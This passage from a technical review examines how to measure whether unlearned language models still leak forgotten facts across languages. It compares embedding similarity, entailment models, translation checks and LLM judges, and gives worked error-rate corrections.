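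Adding references also raises the chance of an accidental match. If a wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of passing the cut-off against each of 12 references, the probability of a false alarm is 22%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a wrong Chinese answer, for example, is unlikely to match a Hebrew reference. Accidental matches are more likely when the languages are closely related or names are left untranslated.

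A tester could use only the reference in the output's own language, but a mixed answer has no single language. The tester could also ignore the template. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Entity Coverage Score, which compares only the key entities that a language model extracts. A multilingual version could look for "master's" or 硕士 anywhere in the output. It would classify all five answers correctly, but "Melanie Ball does not have a master's degree" would still cause a false alarm.

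### Embedding similarity

With a multilingual embedding model, the tester can compute the cosine similarity between the output's embedding, u, and the reference answer's embedding, v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Sentences with the same meaning should score close to 1, the maximum, whatever their language or wording, so in principle this one score handles rewording, language confusion and code-mixing.

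A sentence with one wrong fact is hard to distinguish from the correct sentence because their meanings are almost the same. Suppose that the English reference answer has a similarity of 0.92 with the correct Chinese answer, 0.90 with the false Chinese answer and 0.95 with the false English answer. Any cut-off that accepts the correct Chinese answer also accepts the false English one.

Measurements suggest that such small gaps are realistic. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, tested five embedding models on 1,850 examples. Each example had an English sentence, a correct Greek translation and a copy of that translation into which two translation experts had put a single error. The table gives the range across the five models:

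| Error in the Greek sentence | Correct translation scored higher | Average drop in similarity caused by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 93–99% | 0.019–0.113 |
| Wrong number | 97–99% | 0.013–0.052 |
| Wrong date or time | 93–100% | 0.013–0.039 |
| Negation | 90–95% | 0.015–0.067 |
| Opposite word | 80–92% | 0.007–0.032 |
| Wrong tense or aspect | 47–71% | 0.001–0.006 |
| Wrong pronoun or referent | 40–61% | about 0 |

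When given two translations of the same sentence, the models usually ranked the one with a wrong name, number or date lower. A tester has a harder task, because they have only one output and must decide whether its similarity to the reference answer is high enough. Rewording and the choice of language can also change that similarity by a few hundredths.

The tester could make the task more like the Greek experiment by comparing the output with the correct answer and several false ones, as the truth ratio does. For Melanie Ball, the tester would check whether the output is closest to the sentence about a master's degree. But one of the answers will always be closest, even if the output is a refusal, so the tester would have to remove refusals and gibberish first.

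The results also vary with language. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) altered English sentences and checked whether embedding models rated the original as closer than the altered version to the original's translation, in more than 275 languages. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Models had more trouble when a sentence swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a broader one, such as "penguin" with "bird". Accuracy was higher in languages with more text in CC-100, a large collection of web pages, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 on two data sets. An unlearning test that uses embeddings could therefore show differences between languages that come from the embedding model.

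Accuracy was also lower on longer texts, falling by about 15% to 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. Short factual answers may therefore be easier than the Greek sentences, which averaged about 25 words. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) found that the embedding model LaBSE chose the true translation over altered versions 90% to 95% of the time in a French–German test.

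Several unlearning studies use cosine similarity to compare a model's output after unlearning with the same model's output before unlearning. On the retain set, a low similarity shows that the answers have changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use the score this way in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) does the same.

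Yuan and colleagues also include the similarity between outputs before and after unlearning in their forgetting score, where low similarity counts as forgetting. If the embedding model handles only English, a correct answer in Chinese would improve the forgetting score. Jeung and colleagues use the same similarity measure when a prompt mixes forget and retain questions, but add a judge model because similarity scores may miss subtle traces of retained knowledge.

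### Translation errors in the test data

Multilingual benchmarks usually start from English questions and answers, so translation can introduce errors before the test begins. For *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues translated each English sentence with Google's service, translated it back and had a language model compare the two English versions. They corrected the translation and repeated the process until a human annotator confirmed that the meaning was the same.

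The 2025 data set by Hwang and colleagues combines separately translated templates and attribute values. This keeps the wording consistent, but one mistranslated value would affect the data for every person who has that value. The model would learn the mistake during fine-tuning. An answer that repeated it would then pass exact match but fail a comparison with the English fact.

Skow and colleagues checked their much larger benchmark mainly with automated methods. They translated it with GPT-5.2-chat, translated the results back into English with NLLB-200 and compared the back-translations with the original English. Across question-answer pairs in 54 languages, the median chrF++ score was 69.5 and the median embedding similarity was 0.955.

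These medians suggest that most translations preserve the general meaning, but they can't show that the facts are intact. In the invented example above, replacing a master's degree with a doctorate still gave a chrF++ score of 66. A similarity of 0.955 is 0.045 below a perfect match, which is within the range of average drops caused by a wrong number in the Greek experiment (0.013 to 0.052). The comparison is rough because the texts and languages differ, and one wrong word lowers similarity less in a longer text.

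A round trip also tests both translators at once. GPT-5.4 rated translations into 40 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. For names and numbers, NLLB-200 scored an average of 1.04 points lower than GPT-5.2-chat, and 1.84 points lower in simplified Chinese. Some of the damage may therefore come from translating back with NLLB-200. NLLB-200 could also hide a mistake in the first translation by turning a wrong word back into the right one.

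Skow and colleagues supplemented the round trip with COMETKiwi, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation. COMETKiwi would probably miss some factual errors. In the Greek experiment, Kalogeros and colleagues found that it scored the correct translation higher in 94% of all cases, more often than any of the embedding models. But it did so in only 72% of cases with wrong dates and times and 89% of cases with wrong numbers, and all five embedding models did better on both.

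The researchers flagged a language if its scores were unusually low compared with the other languages' scores. This finds languages with exceptionally poor translations but misses errors that are common across languages. Four languages failed at least two checks: Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian. Skow and colleagues excluded them from fine-tuning but kept them in the benchmark's list of languages.

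Fine-tuning would often fail to raise the probability of a mistranslated answer enough for the route to count. The benchmark would then provide no evidence about that route, so a bad translation would not necessarily look like a leak in its results.

All these checks apply to the questions and reference answers, so they don't measure how accurately a translator or an embedding model would handle the mixed or garbled output of an unlearned model.

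### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In an unlearning test, the output can serve as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis. The entailment score is the share of pairs that the model labels as entailment.

An entailment test removes the main error of embedding similarity, which can match closely related sentences that state different facts. Yuan and colleagues asked an unlearned model for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. The reference answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but the model named Fatima Al-Sabah and repeated the birthplace and date from the question. Their entailment model labelled the two answers a contradiction.

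For the reference answer "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree", a perfect entailment model would give these results:

| Output | Reveals the degree? | Does it imply the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Melanie Ball 拥有硕士学位 (master's) | yes | yes |
| Melanie Ball holds a 硕士 degree | yes | yes |
| Melanie Ball 拥有学士学位 (bachelor's) | no | no |
| Melanie Ball holds a bachelor's, a master's or a doctoral degree | no | no |
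| Melanie Ball does not hold a master's degree | no | no |
| A master's. | yes | no |

The test misses the leak in the last answer because, without the question, the answer does not identify who has the degree. The tester can prevent this by adding the question to the premise.

The direction of the entailment test also matters. "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree in data science" implies the reference answer, but the reference answer does not imply the field of study. A tester who requires each text to imply the other would miss this leak. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* recommends entailment models for recognizing that "born in London" and "born in the UK" are consistent. But if the reference answer is London, an output that names only the UK reveals just part of the fact. Testing whether the output implies the reference answer would correctly avoid counting this as a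 full leak.

Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual entailment model on unlearned models, so the method is practical. But when an unlearned model switches languages, the premise and hypothesis may be in different languages, which makes the task harder. In *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (2025), scores were a few points lower on cross-language pairs than on the same pairs translated into English. Translating first may therefore help an entailment model, as long as the translator does not alter the fact.

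*Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a test that covers every combination of premise and hypothesis language. The test fills logical templates with noun phrases, so it measures general reasoning rather than the ability to notice a wrong date or degree.

Nobody seems to have published error rates for multilingual embeddings or cross-language entailment on the outputs of unlearned models. A tester could get part of this evidence with little work from a benchmark with parallel answers, by pairing each reference answer with correct and false answers in every other language. People who read both languages would still need to label a sample of garbled and mixed outputs by hand.

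## Judge models and their errors

Testers instruct a judge model in ordinary language, so it can accept paraphrases, translations and mixed answers without special software. But testers have to define what counts as revealing a fact, and the judge model makes mistakes.

### Four ways to score an answer

A judge model usually receives the question, the reference answer, the output and a rubric, which is a list of scoring rules. Without the question, the judge can't connect an output such as "A master's." to Melanie Ball's degree. The judge then writes its verdict as a word, a number or a structured record that a program can read.

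The simplest design is a yes/no verdict. Singh and colleagues have Gemini-2.5-Flash answer YES only if the output contains all the requested information. Their rubric accepts converted units, other date formats, rounded numbers, and answers that both state and deny the fact. Gibberish and random repetition count as NO.

A graded scale can record partial leaks. *GRACE*, which proposes a way to choose the examples used for unlearning, has a judge rate leakage from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means that the output contains nothing of the reference answer, 4 to 6 means that it contains fragments or a partial answer, and 1 to 3 means that it largely reproduces the reference answer.

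Skow and colleagues split each reference answer into atomic facts, statements that can be right or wrong independently of each other. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, marks the disclosure of each fact as none, partial or full. They also tell it which language the answer should be in, and it separately flags gibberish and answers in the wrong language.

In the fourth design, the judge rates several qualities of the same answer. Besides leakage, the judge in *GRACE* rates the output's coherence and how well it departs from the reference answer ("deviation quality"), again from 1 to 10.

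One of TOFU's reference answers states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The table shows how a judge that followed each rubric would probably score five invented outputs:

| Output | Yes/no | Leakage, 1–10 | Atomic facts | Deviation and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His father was a florist. | NO | 4–6 | one full, one none | medium, high |
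| I do not know. | NO | 10 | both none | high, high |
| the the the the | NO | 10 | both none, gibberish flag | disputed, low |
| father florist florist mother game game developer | NO | 1–3 | both full, gibberish flag | low, low |
| The complete answer in German | YES | 1–3 | both full, language flag | low, high |

The yes/no rubric misses the partial answer, although that answer reveals half of the private information. This matters little for Less Prominent Facts, where most reference answers are a name, a date or a place, but it matters for TOFU's longer answers. The rubric also misses the garbled answer that names both jobs. Counting garbled text as wrong makes sense on the retain set, because a user can't rely on such an answer, but on the forget set it counts a leak as successful unlearning.

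The other rubrics have weak points too. *GRACE* lists refusals and unrelated content as good deviations from the reference answer. The retain-only model writes fluent false answers, for example that the father was a videographer. These stay close to the reference answer in form, so they may score lower than a refusal.

Averaging several qualities can also hide leaks. The overall forgetting score in *GRACE* is the mean of the three ratings. Two Llama models, both unlearned with negative preference optimization on biology questions, show the effect. They differ only in how the researchers chose the training examples:

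| Choice of examples | Leakage (10 = none) | Deviation | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 10.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| The paper's own method | 6.9 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

The judge found more leakage in the second model's answers, but that model has the better average because its answers are fluent. Across all the experiments, the judge found significantly more leakage with the paper's method than with either alternative. *GRACE* nevertheless concludes that all three methods forget equally well, because its score based on ROUGE-L and answer probability hardly differs between them. That score is 0.99 and 0.97 for the two models in the table.

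The judge's ratings deserve more weight here than the paper gives them, since a model can reveal a fact by paraphrasing it without raising ROUGE-L. But the leakage scale also penalizes similarity in wording, so fluent wrong answers may account for part of the difference.

### Reading the original or an English translation

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues use NLLB-200 to translate the output and the reference answer into English, then have GPT-4o-mini compare the translations. They translate the texts to avoid ambiguity in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues instead give GPT-4o-mini the untranslated texts.

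Translation lets the judge work in English, which it probably reads best, and makes its task more similar across languages. But translation also adds the translator's mistakes and can remove clues the judge needs. While building μ²-Bench, the researchers found a German sentence that said someone's favorite childhood toy was "der Drachen". The word can mean "kite" or "dragon", and Google's translator chose "dragon".

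Suppose that an unlearned model answers an English question about a toy with the German word "Drachen", which can mean "dragon" or "kite", and the English reference answer is "kite". If the answer is translated as "dragon", a judge given only the translation would miss the leak. A judge given the German answer and the question could choose the right meaning.

Translation also hides which language the model used. A tester who translates first therefore needs a separate language detector to measure language confusion.

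GPT-5.4's ratings of translations raise doubts about using NLLB-200 as the translator, and not only for names and numbers. Skow and colleagues report that NLLB-200 averaged 1.99 points lower than GPT-5.2-chat for preserving meaning, on the five-point scale. In traditional Chinese the gap was 3.44 points, so NLLB-200's average there can't have been higher than 1.56.

These ratings cover translation out of English, but judging requires translation into English, which may be better. GPT-5.4 may also give a closely related model higher ratings because of its style. Still, the gap was much larger for Chinese than for Igbo (1.20), a Nigerian language with far less training text. Translating with NLLB-200 could therefore do the most harm in languages that a judge model can already read well. A tester could score the answers with and without translation and have a bilingual person check those where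 the verdicts differ.

### Comparing a judge with a person

Skow and colleagues measured the errors of their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, against human labels. They compared it with a second judge, GPT-5.4, on 11,040 judgments, then drew 60 answers on which the two judges gave the same label and 60 on which they differed. One person labeled these answers, which covered 192 facts. Unlike the six people in Singh and colleagues' comparison, this person did not see the judge's verdicts.

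They report agreement as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| What the raters decided | Agreement | Kappa | Judge's rate minus the person's, in points |
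|---|---|---|---|
| Status of each fact (none, partial, full) | 81.8% | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.77) | – |
| Does the answer leak everything? | 94.7% | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.98) | −4.1 (−9.9 to +0.4) |
| Does the answer disclose anything? | 88.6% | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.87) | −11.4 (−17.9 to −6.2) |

The judge recognized complete leaks well but missed many partial ones. In the last row, the judge and the human rater disagreed on 11.4% of the answers, and the judge's disclosure rate was 11.4 points lower than the person's. Both figures can be right only if the person marked a disclosure in practically every disputed answer and the judge did not, so nearly all of the judge's errors were missed leaks rather than false alarms.

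A judge's sensitivity is the share of real leaks that it detects, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels as harmless. If the agreement, the kappa and the difference in rates all describe the same sample, the person must have found a disclosure in about 45% to 66% of the answers. In that case, the judge's sensitivity to any disclosure was between 0.75 and 0.83, and its specificity was close to 1.

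After unlearning in three languages chosen with COVER, the judge found at least a partial disclosure in 47% to 50% of answers, depending on the model. If it missed the same share of leaks in these answers, the true figure would be between 57% and 67%.

That estimate is rough because the calibration used outputs from Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than any of the models in the main experiments. Some people may also count more outputs as partial disclosures than others do. And because all the calibration outputs came from a Llama model, the comparison can't show whether a Qwen judge treats the outputs of Qwen models differently.

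The most important gap is that Skow and colleagues do not report which languages the 192 facts covered or give agreement figures by language. The kappa of 0.86 therefore cannot support a comparison between, say, English and Nepali.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

*GRACE* used DeepSeek V4-Flash as its main judge and had two other models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, score part of the results again. It reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two raters and for numerical scales:

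alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

| Set | Quality | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Leakage | 0.66 |
| Forget | Deviation quality | 0.45 |
| Forget | Coherence | 0.73 |
| Retain | Preservation of the answer | 0.91 |
| Retain | Coherence and correctness | 0.89 |
| Retain | Semantic quality | 0.86 |

*GRACE* describes the agreement as strong on every quality except deviation. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, however, data are reliable at 0.80 or above, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 allow only tentative conclusions. Agreement on leakage, the rating that matters most for unlearning, is just below 0.667.

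The researchers inspected the answers on which the judges disagreed about deviation. Many contained meaningless repetition. Some judges rated these answers highly because they revealed nothing, and others rated them low because they did not count repetition as a valid way to deviate. The rubric does not specify whether it counts, so a better judge model would not necessarily solve the problem. Skow and colleagues avoid the problem by flagging gibberish separately.

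High agreement would not show that the judges are right, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers reveal a fact, and 10 of those 40 are in Chinese. If three judges all miss those 10 and label the other 90 correctly, alpha is 1 but their sensitivity is only 0.75.

Judge models learn from similar text and receive the same rubric, so some of their mistakes will coincide. This makes a majority vote less helpful than it seems. Three judges that each detect 80% of leaks would detect about 90% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% if they all missed the same leaks.

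Disagreement between judges is more useful for choosing which answers people should check. Skow and colleagues used it this way, drawing half of their sample from disputed answers. They also included answers on which the judges agreed, and only those can reveal mistakes the judges share.

### How well the judge reads each language

A judge can't recognize a fact in a language it doesn't understand. Skow and colleagues tested the models they later unlearned on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. Qwen3-4B, one of these models, had these results:

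| Language | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| English | 91% |
| Chinese | 90% |
| Nepali | 65% |
| Swahili | 44% |
| Hausa | 28% |
| Igbo | 27% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the model understood almost nothing in Hausa or Igbo. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, is newer and almost seven times as large, and it probably reads these languages better. But the leakage results include answers in Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, and the human calibration does not show how many leaks the judge missed in those answers.

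Scores also varied by language before unlearning. The models fine-tuned in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili gave 82% to 89% of the facts in full on average, but only 72% to 78% in Nepali. The same judge apparently scored these answers. The models may have learned the facts less well in Nepali, or the judge may have missed some correct answers. Either way, a tester who looked only at results after unlearning would overestimate how much the models had forgotten in Nepali.

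The direction of a judge model's language bias is hard to predict. If the judge detects facts best in English, it will miss more leaks in other languages, and the tested model will seem to have forgotten more in those languages. If the judge tends to accept unclear non-English answers as matching the reference, it will report more false leaks outside English.

A rubric can favor one script. Singh and colleagues require surnames to appear exactly as in the reference answer. This works for their English test, but if the reference answer is "Bridget Bishop", a judge that follows the rule literally would reject "Бриджит Бишоп", the same name in Russian. A multilingual rubric should accept names in other scripts.

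The test suggested for embeddings and entailment would also reveal a judge's worst problems. It pairs each reference answer with correct and false answers in other languages, which *μ²-Bench* would make easy because it draws its facts from fixed lists of values in 12 languages. Labeling real outputs by hand takes far more work. To measure a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within 5 points, bilingual people would need to find about 250 real leaks per language, or about 3,000 across all 12.

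### Correcting an observed rate

Once a tester knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true leakage rate follows from the observed one. If p is the true share of answers that reveal the fact, the judge reports the leaks that it detects plus its false alarms:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

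Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test is imperfect. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 40% implies a true rate of 0.37 / 0.77, or about 48%.

The corrected rate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the sensitivity were 0.70, the same observed rate would give a corrected rate of 55%, and if it were 0.90, 43%. The correction also magnifies random variation. With 400 answers, an observed rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which grows to 6 after dividing by 0.77, not counting uncertainty about the error rates.

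When leakage is very low, most of the leaks a judge reports are false alarms. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would report 3% leakage for a model that reveals nothing. If the judge reports 2%, the formula gives a negative number, and the tester can conclude only that the leakage is close to zero.

Judge errors also shrink the measured difference between two models. The same error rates as before multiply every difference by 0.77, so a true difference of 39 points between an unlearned model and the retain-only model appears as 30 points. These errors can't reverse the models' order as long as the error rates are the same for both, but the rates may differ if one model refuses and the other writes in a mixture of languages.

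False alarms matter much more under the worst-case rule that Singh and colleagues use. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 and independent errors would raise at least one false alarm for 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, of completely forgotten facts if each fact were tested with 30 prompts.

Their own judge must do far better than this on refusals, because it gave no false alarms in 3,000 verdicts on answers from the JensUn model, which had learned to reply "No idea". A benchmark that uses the worst-case rule should measure the judge's specificity on fluent wrong answers, which are harder to judge than refusals.

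### How judge errors create false differences between languages

If a judge's error rates vary by language, equal forgetting can look unequal. In this invented example, a model has truly kept 40% of the facts in both English and Swahili. For simplicity, the model revealed every fact before unlearning, and the retain-only model reveals none:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
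| Judge's specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Observed before unlearning | 95% | 60% |
| Observed for the retain-only model | 2% | 10% |
| Observed after unlearning | 39% | 30% |

A tester who compared only the last row would conclude that unlearning had worked better in Swahili. But if the model had kept only 5% of the facts, the judge's figures would be 7% in English and 13% in Swahili, and unlearning would seem to have failed in Swahili.

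The tester can apply Skow and colleagues' residual access formula to the judge's verdicts to remove both errors without knowing either error rate. The formula gives (39 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 0.40 in English and (30 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.40 in Swahili. This works because the judge's errors scale and shift all three rates in a language in the same way, and the formula cancels both changes.

The estimate of residual access depends on the judge making errors at the same rate for all three models. Unlearning can change that rate by making a model's answers more garbled or mixed. If the judge misses more leaks in such answers, the estimate will be too low. The tester should therefore label outputs from both the original and the unlearned model.

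Scores that combine verdicts from several languages can be sensitive to small errors. Hwang and colleagues found that their Knowledge Persistence Score reached 0.44 with Hebrew and Tamil as base languages but at most 0.17 with English. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 facts in all eight languages and the other 20 in none, and a judge detects 80% of the correct answers in Tamil and 95% in the other languages. Assume too that the judge never accepts a wrong answer and that its misses are independent.

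With Tamil as the base, the judge marks 36 facts as lost: 20 that the model lacks and 16 that it has but the judge missed. In each other language, the judge then finds about 15 of those 16, so the score is 0.42. With English as the base, the judge misses only 4 facts that the model has, and the score is about 0.15. Only the judge's errors vary by language in this example, yet the gap between the scores is about as large as the one Hwang and colleagues measured. Their gap may still be real, but checking it would require the judge's error rates in Tamil and Hebrew.

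### Cost, model versions and reproducibility

A judge model is slower than ROUGE, which a program can compute for thousands of answers in seconds. The worst-case test on Less Prominent Facts requires 3,000 verdicts for each unlearned model. Singh and colleagues make fewer requests by putting five answers in each, but one answer might then influence the verdict on the next.

Cost also limits sample sizes. The judge compared the general quality of an unlearned model's answers with the original model's, using 300 answers for the main results and 100 for the others. With 100 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of up to 10 points, compared with 6 for 300.

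Testing in many languages multiplies the number of verdicts needed from the judge. Judging 50 facts on all 30,276 routes in Skow and colleagues' benchmark would take about 1.5 million verdicts per model. They use answer probability to compare large numbers of routes and use the judge only for routes in six languages at a time. A tester with a limited budget could do the same and use the judge where answer probability suggests that a fact is gone, since a missed leak would do the most harm there.

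Companies can change or withdraw the models they offer online, and a new version may have different error rates. If a judge's sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while its specificity stays at 0.97, the observed leakage rate rises from 40% to 45% even though the true rate is still 48%. A tester who scored one unlearning method before the update and a newer one after it might therefore conclude that the newer method was worse when both leaked equally.

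Singh and colleagues reduce this risk by naming the exact version of their judge, a preview release of Gemini-2.5-Flash from September 2025, but other researchers can repeat their test only while Google offers that release. Skow and colleagues use judges with open weights, as does *GRACE*, so anyone can store these judges and run them again. Skow and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so the judge always chooses the most probable next token. This removes deliberate randomness, though small differences in hardware and software can still change a verdict.

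A tester who has to change judge models can score the same outputs with the old and new judges and compare both sets of scores with the same human labels, but only if the tester has saved the outputs as well as the final scores. The tester must also publish the judge's prompt, because a rule about partial answers or gibberish can change the result as much as a new model does.

On RWKU, about 1% of Singh and colleagues' requests to the judge failed or returned something other than YES or NO. They removed the affected questions, about 1.5% of the total, from every model's results, which keeps the comparison between models fair. Counting each failed request as NO would have recorded it as successful forgetting.
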